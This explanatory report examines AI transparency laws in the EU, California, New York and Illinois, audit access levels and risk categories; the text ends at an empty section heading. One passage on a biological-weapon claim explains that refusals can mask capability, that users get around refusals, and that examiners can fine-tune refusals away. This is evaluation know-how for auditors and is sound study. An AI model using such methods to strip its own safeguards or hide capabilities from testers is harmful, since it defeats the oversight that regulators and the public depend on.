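# The Limits of Transparency-Based AI Regulation: Published Frameworks and Access to How Systems Work

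## What AI transparency rules require and what access means

AI transparency laws require companies to disclose how they build, test and manage their AI systems. The newest cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which companies train on very large amounts of text and other data and offer for thousands of uses. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed one. None of the four laws requires a government to approve a model before its release. Developers write documents about their safety practices and models, publish some of them and send others to a public office in confidence. They risk a fine if a document is missing or misleading.

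How much an outsider learns from disclosure depends on what a company reveals and who can see it. Public debate about "transparency" tends to treat these as the same thing. A company can publish a great deal about its procedures and nothing about its model, or show a regulator test results that the public never sees.

### What comes into view, and for whom

Process disclosure means publishing how a developer says it assesses and manages risk. Developers usually do this in a safety framework, a standing document that covers their models in general, including ones they have not built yet. It sets out which capabilities the company would regard as dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it will do if a model has them. Capability disclosure means publishing what testers found a model able or inclined to do, usually as test results. These normally appear in a system card, which a company issues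 with a particular model to report its tests, limits and safeguards.

The model's internals, which underlie both, are the numbers that produce its outputs. Weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from a particular input, so they change with every prompt while the weights stay fixed. Gradients measure how much a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a refusal, would change with a slight change to each weight or each piece of the input. Fine-tuning is extra training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour.

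Any of this can be available to some audiences and not others. California's SB 53, whose full text is in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish their frameworks on their websites. They must also assess the risks of using their own models inside the company, but a summary of those assessments goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and is exempt from the state's public records act. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in the published documents if they describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

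Auditors are a third type of reader, besides the public and the state. In an audit, an outside party checks a developer's claims or conduct against a standard. An evaluation is narrower because it tests only the model. A company can pass an audit of its paperwork even if no outsider has evaluated its model, and outsiders can evaluate a model whose developer has not passed such an audit.

### Four kinds of access

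Reading documents can reveal only so much about an AI system, and to learn more, someone has to examine the model or the company. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard terms for the types of access this involves, taking three from software testing and adding a fourth. To see how they differ, suppose an employer uses a language model to screen job applications, and an auditor wants to know whether it treats applicants differently based on their names.

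Black-box access means being able only to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Every chatbot user has this access. An auditor can use it to submit the same CV under two names and compare the results.

With grey-box access, the auditor also sees part of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each output or some of the activations. For example, the model might mark both CVs "invite" but give that answer a probability of 95 percent for one name and 55 percent for the other, a difference the auditor couldn't see from the answers alone.

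White-box access is full use of a model's weights, activations and gradients, including the ability to fine-tune it. With this access, the auditor can trace which activations respond to the name, suppress them, and check whether the gap closes. The auditor can also use gradients to search for the wording that makes the gap widest, which a black-box tester would have to guess.

Outside-the-box access is access to information about a system's development and deployment: its training data, code, internal test results, and explanations from staff. Here the auditor might find ten years of one firm's skewed hiring decisions in the training data, which would explain the pattern without any need to query the model.

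Each level of access, from black-box to grey-box to white-box, allows everything the previous level allows. Outside-the-box access is separate from these levels. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques, a person with all the weights still cannot evaluate the training data, and running even a simple test requires access to the model, however complete the records are. Each kind of access also varies in degree. Casper and colleagues point out that a short model card and comprehensive training records both count as outside-the-box information, though a reader learns far more from the records.

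Companies guard weights closely because anyone with a copy can run the model and strip out its safeguards. The usual solution is structured access, in which the auditor works with the internals through a controlled interface or at a secure site and never receives a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues call a broad version of this "de facto white-box" access, which they say allows every white-box technique except copying the model's parameters. If they are right, the security argument against handing over weights is much weaker when applied to letting auditors use them.

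### The four laws

All four laws identify the most powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, used to train them. This number is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas they discover a model's capabilities only in testing.

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build on its model, and publish a summary of the training content. If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.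 The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework and a report on each model, and send both to the Commission's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

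California followed with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The act defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, including later fine-tuning. "Large frontier developers", those with more than 500 million dollars of gross revenue in the previous year, affiliates included, must publish and follow a framework on ten topics, from capability thresholds to the security of the model's weights. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Smaller companies with a frontier model have to publish only product facts such as the release date, supported languages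 and intended uses. Both groups must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The Attorney General can seek up to 1 million dollars per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026, when the governor signed an amendment to the 2025 original, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's text closely, with the same two thresholds and nearly the same list of documents. It is stricter in places, since developers have 72 hours to report an incident and must describe their practices "in detail", and large ones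 must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can add reporting duties by regulation. Penalties are up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for each later one. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the state has already opened its registration portal, and its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

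The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, point out that, unlike the California and New York laws, it requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit start on 1 January 2028. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The thresholds match those of the other two states, and the deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours. The penalties are the same as New York's, and failing to have an audit counts as a violation.

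The state fines are small for companies of this size. A fine of 1 million dollars is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold and less for larger companies, though violations can add up. The European ceiling, by contrast, rises with turnover. The main penalty clause in each of the three state laws applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller firm that skips its transparency report faces no fine under that clause.

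No federal statute overrides the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (29 November 2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts to override them in the past year. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of these three laws. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed that more protective state laws remain in force.

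The state laws barely cover model internals. All three define "model weight" but use the term only in security provisions. Frameworks must describe how the company protects unreleased weights, and companies must report any theft of weights that leads to death or injury. Any right that regulators or auditors have to inspect a model must come from other clauses.

### One claim, seen through each kind of evidence

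Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of such a weapon, if the resulting incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form.

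"Cannot" in the announcement could mean three things, each calling for different precautions. The model might lack the knowledge altogether. It might have the knowledge but refuse to share it, which is a weaker assurance because users sometimes get around refusals. Or it might share freely, but only information already available in libraries.

A reader of the company's framework could learn what the company would count as dangerous help, which tests it intends to run, who decides on release, and what extra safeguards would follow a bad result. This process disclosure has some force, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. But the framework is a standing document, so its text could be identical whether the new model was harmless or very good at teaching people to build weapons.

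The system card comes closer because it gives evidence about this model. Suppose it reports that the model correctly answered 20 percent of a set of questions on laboratory troubleshooting, while specialists answered 50 percent (both figures are invented). That result covers only those questions, under the prompts and tools the testers used. A low score may reflect too little elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Some of the failures may also be refusals rather than ignorance, unless the testers used a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals. One competent set of instructions from the model would refute the claim that it cannot give them, but no number of poor answers can prove that claim.

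An outsider with black-box access could put new questions to the model, which guards against tests chosen to make it look good. But if the outsider gets a refusal, they cannot tell whether it came from the model itself or from a separate filter the company placed in front of the model. Casper and colleagues list this among the limits of black-box testing.

White-box access lets an examiner test whether a model that supposedly "cannot" do something actually lacks the ability. The examiner can fine-tune the refusals away and ask the troubleshooting questions again. If the score rises from 20 percent to 60 after brief training on examples that contain no biology, the knowledge was already in the model, and the original claim reflected its refusals rather than a lack of ability. If the score stays at 20 percent, the claim is much more credible, though a more skilled examiner might still get a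 higher score. The choice of training examples matters a good deal because fine-tuning on virology papers may teach the model what the test was supposed to detect.

With outside-the-box access, which includes the company's records, an auditor could check things that can't be determined from the weights alone. These include whether the developer removed dangerous material from the training data, whether it released the same model it tested, and whether it published only the favorable results of its weapons tests.

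The legal standard for the announcement is more lenient than any of these examiners' would be. All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that ran a weak test, got a low score and sincerely announced that its model cannot help build a weapon may well be wrong without having broken the law. In Illinois, the yearly audit has to cover the section of the act that contains the ban on false statements. Under a strict reading, an auditor there would have to look into whether the claim is true, while a looser reading would only require confirming that the company ran the tests it promised in its framework.

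## The argument for regulating by publication

California first considered a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which put more weight on developers' liability for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. They reported in June 2025, and about three weeks later Wiener expanded SB 53, his next proposal, into a disclosure bill based on their recommendations. Bills in other states changed in the same way. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, attributes this shift from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

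### What supporters argue

Detailed rules for AI can go out of date quickly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, critics of SB 1047 said its threshold might eventually cover routine models while missing smaller ones that more efficient training had made dangerous. In the American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that detailed rules can't keep up with AI, so regulation should start with mandatory disclosure. A disclosure law requires developers to report the tests they choose to run, and they can change those tests as testing improves. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, makes a similar case in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*. It expects agreement on safety standards and evaluation methods to take months or years, and it proposes disclosure in the meantime.

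Supporters also value disclosure for the evidence it produces. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that governments may lock in bad policy if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They propose that developers disclose the evidence behind their safety practices now so that lawmakers can write better laws later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly presents SB 53 as a way to build that evidence without halting the development of a valuable technology.

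*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by Newsom's experts, supports this argument with the history of two industries that knew more about their products than they admitted. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. In both cases the public would have benefited a good deal from seeing the internal files. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about their models.

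The remaining reason is that a law can make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to test their models and adopt safety protocols. According to Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, SB 53 writes those commitments into law and creates a level playing field. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, an opinion piece on New York's law, argues that voluntary promises tend to erode because a company whose competitors skip safety steps and release first comes under pressure to do the same. A binding rule relieves that pressure because it applies to the competitors too.

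Put as premises, the case looks roughly like this:

1. What a developer publishes is true and complete.
2. Someone outside the company can interpret it.
3. That person can act on what they learn.
4. The prospect of this changes what the developer does.

The argument about enforceable promises depends on all four, but the argument about evidence depends only on the first three, since legislators could learn from the documents even if no developer changed its behaviour.

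The argument about speed is an objection to detailed rules, so it favours disclosure only if there is no third option. There is at least one, which is for a legislature to impose a general duty to develop AI safely and let a regulator fill in the details over time. Some of the California report's own success stories are also detailed rules. Building codes, for example, limit the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, and officials keep revising the codes as engineering advances. Bommasani and colleagues answer that AI changes much faster than seat belts did and crosses borders in a way that buildings don't. That's a fair reply, but disclosure laws have not fully escaped the problem either, since the three state laws still use a fixed amount of computation to decide which developers they cover.

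### Is the published information true and complete?

Advocates of AI disclosure often hold up nutrition labels as a model, but the US record of policing those labels is not encouraging, according to figures compiled in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) randomly sampled products and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Some of those errors may have been small or honest. But the FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, both stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims, so shoppers in those years mostly had to trust manufacturers to label food accurately.

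Shen and colleagues see the same weakness in AB 2013, a 2024 California law that requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online. The law names no agency to enforce it and has no provision for checking the summaries. The Attorney General could probably sue under the state's general unfair competition law, which carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

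The incentive to comply may be even weaker than the small penalty suggests. A developer that honestly lists copyrighted books or personal data in its summary gives potential plaintiffs evidence for a copyright or privacy suit, which could cost far more than breaking AB 2013. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer might rationally choose not to comply. An outsider would also struggle to detect a false summary by prompting the model, because a model can memorise a text without reproducing it.

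The frontier laws are stronger on enforcement. SB 53 names an enforcer, and its maximum penalty per violation is 400 times that of AB 2013. The state bans on false statements also make outright lying risky for a large developer, at least where someone could later prove the lie.

Completeness is harder to secure, because companies have to decide what a duty covers before they can comply with it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of shared code for the Ruby programming language. OpenAI did not report it under the European Union's rules, and LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear. If so, a regulator could miss serious incidents even if no company knowingly broke the law.

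Supporters such as Bommasani and colleagues want to counter concealment by legally protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models, so that the public doesn't depend only on what a company chooses to reveal. SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks. An insider could expose a developer that hid a bad test result, much as internal documents eventually exposed the tobacco companies.

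But the tobacco and oil companies had good research and kept it quiet, whereas an AI developer with weak tests can be sincerely wrong. This seems to be the weakest point of the historical analogy. Bommasani and colleagues themselves write that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science, and neither a whistleblower nor a perfectly honest report can reveal a danger that nobody in the company has noticed.

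### Can anyone interpret it?

A true statement may still not answer the reader's question. Shen and colleagues identified the purposes behind calls for openness about training data and matched each with the least information that would serve it. Someone who wants to know whether a developer used any personal data needs only a general description. Someone who wants to know whether the developer used *their* data needs to be able to query the dataset and get a yes or no. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represents the population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset.

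AB 2013 requires developers only to describe their training data. A novelist can learn from a summary that the data included copyrighted books, but not whether their own novel was among them. Shen and colleagues call this a "specification gap", meaning that the law requires too little to achieve its stated purpose. Enforcement cannot close this gap, because a developer can comply fully without disclosing whether the novel was used.

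The media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford named a broader form of this problem "seeing without knowing". Shen and colleagues cite them for the view that transparency for its own sake may not make anyone accountable for what an algorithm does. In an extreme case, if a company published every weight of its model, readers would see billions of numbers but know very little about how the model behaves without a lot of further work.

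The volume and format of disclosures also limit their usefulness. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that most people find the large number of mandatory disclosures neither comprehensible nor useful. AB 2013 sets no standard format, so readers can't easily compare developers. California's earlier privacy disclosures also lacked a standard format, and critics called them "functionally useless". The European Commission did better by giving developers a template for their summaries of training content.

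Supporters can reply that ordinary consumers were never the main audience. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The public and scientists would evaluate them and offer feedback, with no regulator's approval required. Bommasani and colleagues likewise favour publication over private reports to government in many cases, because journalists, academics and members of the public are often the first to notice harm from a technology.

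This reply has some force. One capable reader can explain a document to thousands of others, so it doesn't matter much if most people never open it. An expert can also spot a missing test or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results. But the expert can't tell from the document alone whether the results are right, because a safety case built on a faulty test could still look convincing.

A law can make disclosures easier to interpret by narrowing what they must cover. New York City did this in 2021 with Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that employers use in hiring. Cen and Alur (2024) describe how it works in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. An independent auditor must test each tool for disparate impact, a difference in outcomes between groups such as men and women, before an employer first uses it and every year after that. The employer must publish a summary,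 and the city can fine it up to $1,500 per instance.

The summary gives a job applicant a measurement of one specific thing, made by someone other than the employer. Of the disclosure laws discussed so far, this one probably comes closest to answering the reader's question, and it does so by leaving out almost everything else about the tool. There is no equivalent measurement for catastrophic risk, so the frontier laws mostly require developers to describe their methods.

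### Can the reader act on it?

Lawyers at the firm Akerman compare the Illinois law to federal securities law. The state makes developers publish information and leaves the public to judge which models are good or bad, on the principle of "buyer beware". A business that dislikes a developer's safety framework can buy from someone else, just as an investor who dislikes a company's accounts can sell the shares.

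The comparison works less well for catastrophic risk. Most of the people an engineered pandemic would harm are not the developer's customers, so they can't stop buying its products. Bommasani and colleagues concede that individuals can't meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society. The comparison also leaves out auditing, which spares investors from having to take a company's accounts on trust. As Cen and Alur note, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made financial audits commonplace as a way to detect fraud and confirm that company reports are accurate and complete. A separate board oversees the auditors.

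Private lawsuits give readers little more power. Shen and colleagues explain that a private plaintiff under AB 2013 has to show a financial loss caused by the failure to disclose. An author whose book a developer used without permission was presumably harmed by the use, not by the missing summary. Even a successful plaintiff could get only a court order or restitution, so an author would do better to sue over copyright. Food law lets competitors sue over misleading claims, as the juice company POM Wonderful did when it sued Coca-Cola. A rival AI developer would have the expertise to recognise a misleading safety claim, but the frontier laws don't rely on competitors for enforcement.

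That leaves public officials, who can penalise missing documents, false statements and broken frameworks. But if a developer truthfully reports that its model has a dangerous capability and that its framework allows the release anyway, SB 53 gives the Attorney General nothing to enforce. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the act "a pure disclosure regime" for this sort of reason and asks for outside standards, independent audits and the authority to block a release. The essay is right that no official can stop a release simply because the published evidence looks alarming, though "pure" is a little strong, since developers must follow the frameworks they publish.

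Supporters would say that legislators are the most important readers of these documents. If the documents reveal a serious problem, a legislature can pass a stricter law, and it will have better grounds for doing so than it had in 2024. However, some of the evidence will reach the public with little detail. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Legislators could learn from such a report that incidents are becoming more common, but it would help them much less in working out which safety practice failed.

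It's also too early to tell whether disclosure leads to better law. Singer and colleagues point out that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, which counts in favour of the act's design. But both states finished their laws before California's first yearly report was due, so they seem to have borrowed California's approach more than they learned from what developers had disclosed under it.

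### Does it change what developers do?

A disclosure requirement can change what a company does before anyone reads the disclosure, as long as the company expects someone to read it. Shen and colleagues give a plausible example. Some AI companies' terms of use forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. A developer that knows it will have to describe where its data came from may decide not to use such outputs.

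Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the benefits of transparency are often hard to measure because they are diffuse and indirect. Shen and colleagues cite a study by Archon Fung and others of 18 disclosure policies in various fields, which found that public disclosure was frequently ineffective or even counterproductive. Sometimes the information was poor, and sometimes companies found loopholes. The policies that worked could last and were built around the people who would use the information. This puts some burden on supporters of AI disclosure to explain who the users are and what they will do, though it doesn't show that disclosure will fail.

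Cigarette warnings are a discouraging case. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on each pack saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues report that the companies had lobbied for this mild wording and against stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. In their view, a stronger warning would have changed smoking habits more. The companies' internal research came out largely through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general. The settlement required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Much of the disclosure and accountability therefore came from liability, which state AI bills have been moving away from.

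Under the frontier laws, a company that breaks its published framework can be fined, whereas before it could only be criticized. Cigarette warnings had no such mechanism. The possibility of a fine is probably the strongest part of the case for these laws. It also partly answers the worry about competition, because a company that quietly drops a safety step to release sooner takes a legal risk.

The laws fix the topics that a framework must cover but leave most of the content to the developer, so developers face the same requirements only in that each has to promise something. A cautious developer might commit to strict limits while its competitor commits to very little, and both would comply. The prospect of a fine could make frameworks vaguer, since a vague promise is harder to break. A developer can also revise its framework, and in Illinois it has 30 days to publish a material change.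 If competition weakens voluntary promises, as Transformer's article argues, it could presumably weaken the promises in these frameworks too, though the changes would be more public.

Defenders might answer that openness does constrain companies, because a company that weakens its framework has to do so in front of its employees, customers and critics. That may be true, but how much it holds companies back depends on whether those people notice, how much they care and what they can do about it.

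### Where supporters want verification

Supporters of disclosure mostly agree with these criticisms, and some of them made the criticisms themselves. Five of the ten people who wrote the paper on data transparency also worked on the California report, including Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers. That report describes transparency as "often insufficient" and, under the slogan "trust but verify", calls for further mechanisms to check what companies publish. It cites the energy industry as a case where outside assessment could have given policymakers much better evidence.

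Cen and Alur give an example of disclosure and auditing working together. American carmakers must disclose their cars' fuel economy. They check the figures themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency can audit them. Buyers can use the published figures to compare cars, but the comparison is useful only because someone other than the manufacturer can check the figures.

Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as already combining trust with verification, since it empowers government bodies to check what developers claim. They say California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first task is important because a state that can't evaluate a model has little way of checking a developer's claims about it, even if it has the legal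 authority to do so.

People who dislike heavy regulation can also favour verification. Dean Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and later served on the advisory group for *Trust but Verify*. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he rejects licensing because it would concentrate too much power in one body, but he still wants someone to verify safety claims and thinks private organisations could do much of this. He has since joined OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California report and write its successor, has joined Anthropic. Their arguments don't depend on where they work now, but who does the checking matters more when experts move so easily between policy work and AI companies.

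New York nearly joined Illinois in requiring yearly outside audits. Its legislature passed a similar requirement in the original RAISE Act. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the requirement was dropped from the final law after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

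## What risk categories say about a model

An AI system's legal category determines whether a company has to disclose anything about it, and to whom. Some categories are based on use, so software for ranking job applicants faces stricter rules than software for suggesting recipes. Others are based on measures of the model or its maker, such as training computation or company revenue. The European Union's AI Act sorts by use and by training computation, while the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois sort only by the model and its maker. A regulator can apply any of these tests without looking at how a model works, so it's easy to infer too much about a model from its category.

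### Sorting by use

The AI Act's strictest tier prohibits practices such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. The next tier covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell if the systems meet a long list of requirements. According to the European Commission, a system can fall into this tier because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because it has a use listed in the act's Annex III, which includes hiring, education and policing. A third tier, often called limited risk, mainly imposes duties to inform people. For example, a chatbot's users must know they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes need a label.

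The tier depends on a system's "intended purpose". The act defines this as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, according to the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The same model, with identical weights, can therefore be inside both a high-risk hiring tool and an unregulated recipe assistant, because the "high-risk" label is based on what a tool is for and doesn't describe the model inside it.

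The provider also makes the first decision about a tool's risk category. If it concludes that a tool used in a listed field poses no significant risk, it can treat the tool as exempt, provided it records its reasoning and registers the tool. Draft Commission guidelines would narrow this exemption for employers. According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even when a human makes the final choice.

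One new prohibition does depend on what a system can do. Since 2 December 2026 the act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as any system that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design, training or capabilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". This test is probably workable because a few outputs are enough to prove the capability, whereas it is much harder to prove that a system can help with, say, a biological weapon.

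The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the digital omnibus, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules for Annex III uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The limited-risk duties kept their date of 2 August 2026, although providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output as AI-generated.

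A high-risk system that goes on sale before the rules start is also exempt until its design changes significantly. Selling one unit before then is enough to exempt later copies. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay on the market for years without any of the documents described below. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

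### What the high-risk category triggers

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. The deployer, such as an employer that uses the system, has fewer. The table marks where the act requires information about how a system reaches its outputs, rather than its purpose or performance.

| Duty | Who gets the information | Facts about how the system reaches its outputs |
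|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex IV) | Regulators and any outside assessor | Yes, in general terms |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The deployer | Only "where applicable" |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | For most listed uses, nobody but the provider | None beyond the documentation |
| Access for authorities (Article 74) | National regulators | Source code, as a last resort |
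| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | The person affected | Possibly, depending on how courts read it |

The technical documentation must give the most detail. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, lists what it must contain, including the system's purpose, any models from other companies, the origin of the training data, signed test reports, and accuracy for particular groups of people. The provider must also describe the system's "general logic" and "the relevance of the different parameters". If a credit score is calculated from twelve factors, the provider could list them and how much each one counts, and a reader could then work out anyone's score by hand. Nobody can do that for a neural network with billions of weights. Its provider will more likely describe the architecture and what training optimised the network for, and the same description would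 fit both a fair model and a biased one.

Developers' voluntary documents suggest that they rarely explain how their models work internally. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used Annex IV as one basis for a scheme to score AI documentation, and also reviewed 100 model cards, which are short public descriptions of models, on the sharing platform Hugging Face. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 20 percent mentioned interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its outputs. Providers may write more once a regulator can demand it. The review also counted only whether a topic appeared, so a false account of how a model works would count the same as a true one.

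*Article 13* in the Commission's edition requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must include information that helps explain outputs, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system generates no such information could argue that it doesn't have to include any, though it might then struggle to show that deployers can interpret the outputs.

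A conformity assessment establishes that a system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. For hiring tools and most other Annex III uses, *Article 43* leaves this assessment to the provider. The provider checks its own quality management and technical file, following the procedure in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

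Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need an independent assessor called a notified body. Under *Annex VII*, this assessor can see the training data and run its own tests. If every other reasonable means of checking fails, it can examine the trained model, "including its relevant parameters". The drafters therefore foresaw that documents and ordinary tests might not settle whether a system complies. But they gave the power to examine the model to notified bodies, which providers of hiring tools don't have to use, although the Commission can extend the procedure to other uses.

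Article 74 gives national regulators full access to the documentation and data sets. They can see source code only if they need it to judge compliance and if tests and documents have proved insufficient. Source code is the program that trains or runs a model. It doesn't contain the weights the model learned, so an inspector could read every line without finding out why the model ranks one applicant above another. Article 74 doesn't mention weights, though regulators keep their general powers under EU product law. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can also obtain the documentation through the regulator.

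The last duty, under *Article 86*, is to give a person whom a decision significantly harms "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants this to include how the system used the information and reached a specific outcome. The article could support that reading, but it could also support a much narrower one, in which the employer only has to say that it used a score and what the cut-off was.

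It is also unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027.

### A hiring tool built on a general model

Suppose a small software company sells a tool that scores job applicants from 1 to 10. The tool sends each CV to a large developer's general-purpose model, with an instruction to rate how well the applicant fits the job. The company's documentation gives the tool's purpose, the name of the model and the wording of the instruction. It also reports that the scores agreed with recruiters' ratings for 88 percent of 2,000 test CVs, with similar rates for men and women (the figures are invented). Suppose also that the model gives lower scores to anyone with a two-year gap in employment, without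 being instructed to.

Every statement in the file could be true without revealing the penalty. If the recruiters in the test also disliked gaps, the penalty would raise the rate of agreement, so the accuracy figure might conceal it. A woman who spent two years caring for a parent could ask why the employer rejected her and learn that she scored 4 and that the employer interviewed people who scored 6 or more. The tool could also generate a written reason, but nothing in the file would show that this reason had produced the score.

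The documents give no reason to suspect the penalty. Someone who did suspect it could confirm it with only black-box access, by submitting the same CV with and without the gap.

The software company cannot fill in the missing part alone, since it has never had the model's weights. As amended by the omnibus, Article 25 requires it and the model's developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply with the act, and a breach can lead to a fine. Similarly, if one company turns another's finished system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing, unless it clearly specified in advance that its system is not for high-risk use.

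Both duties extend only as far as the act's own requirements. If a description of the architecture satisfies the demand for "general logic", the model's developer has to give the software company little more than that. If a regulator's investigation stalls for lack of information about the underlying model, it can turn to the Commission's AI Office under *Article 75*. The office has its own powers to examine general-purpose models and must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

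### Two models with the same training compute

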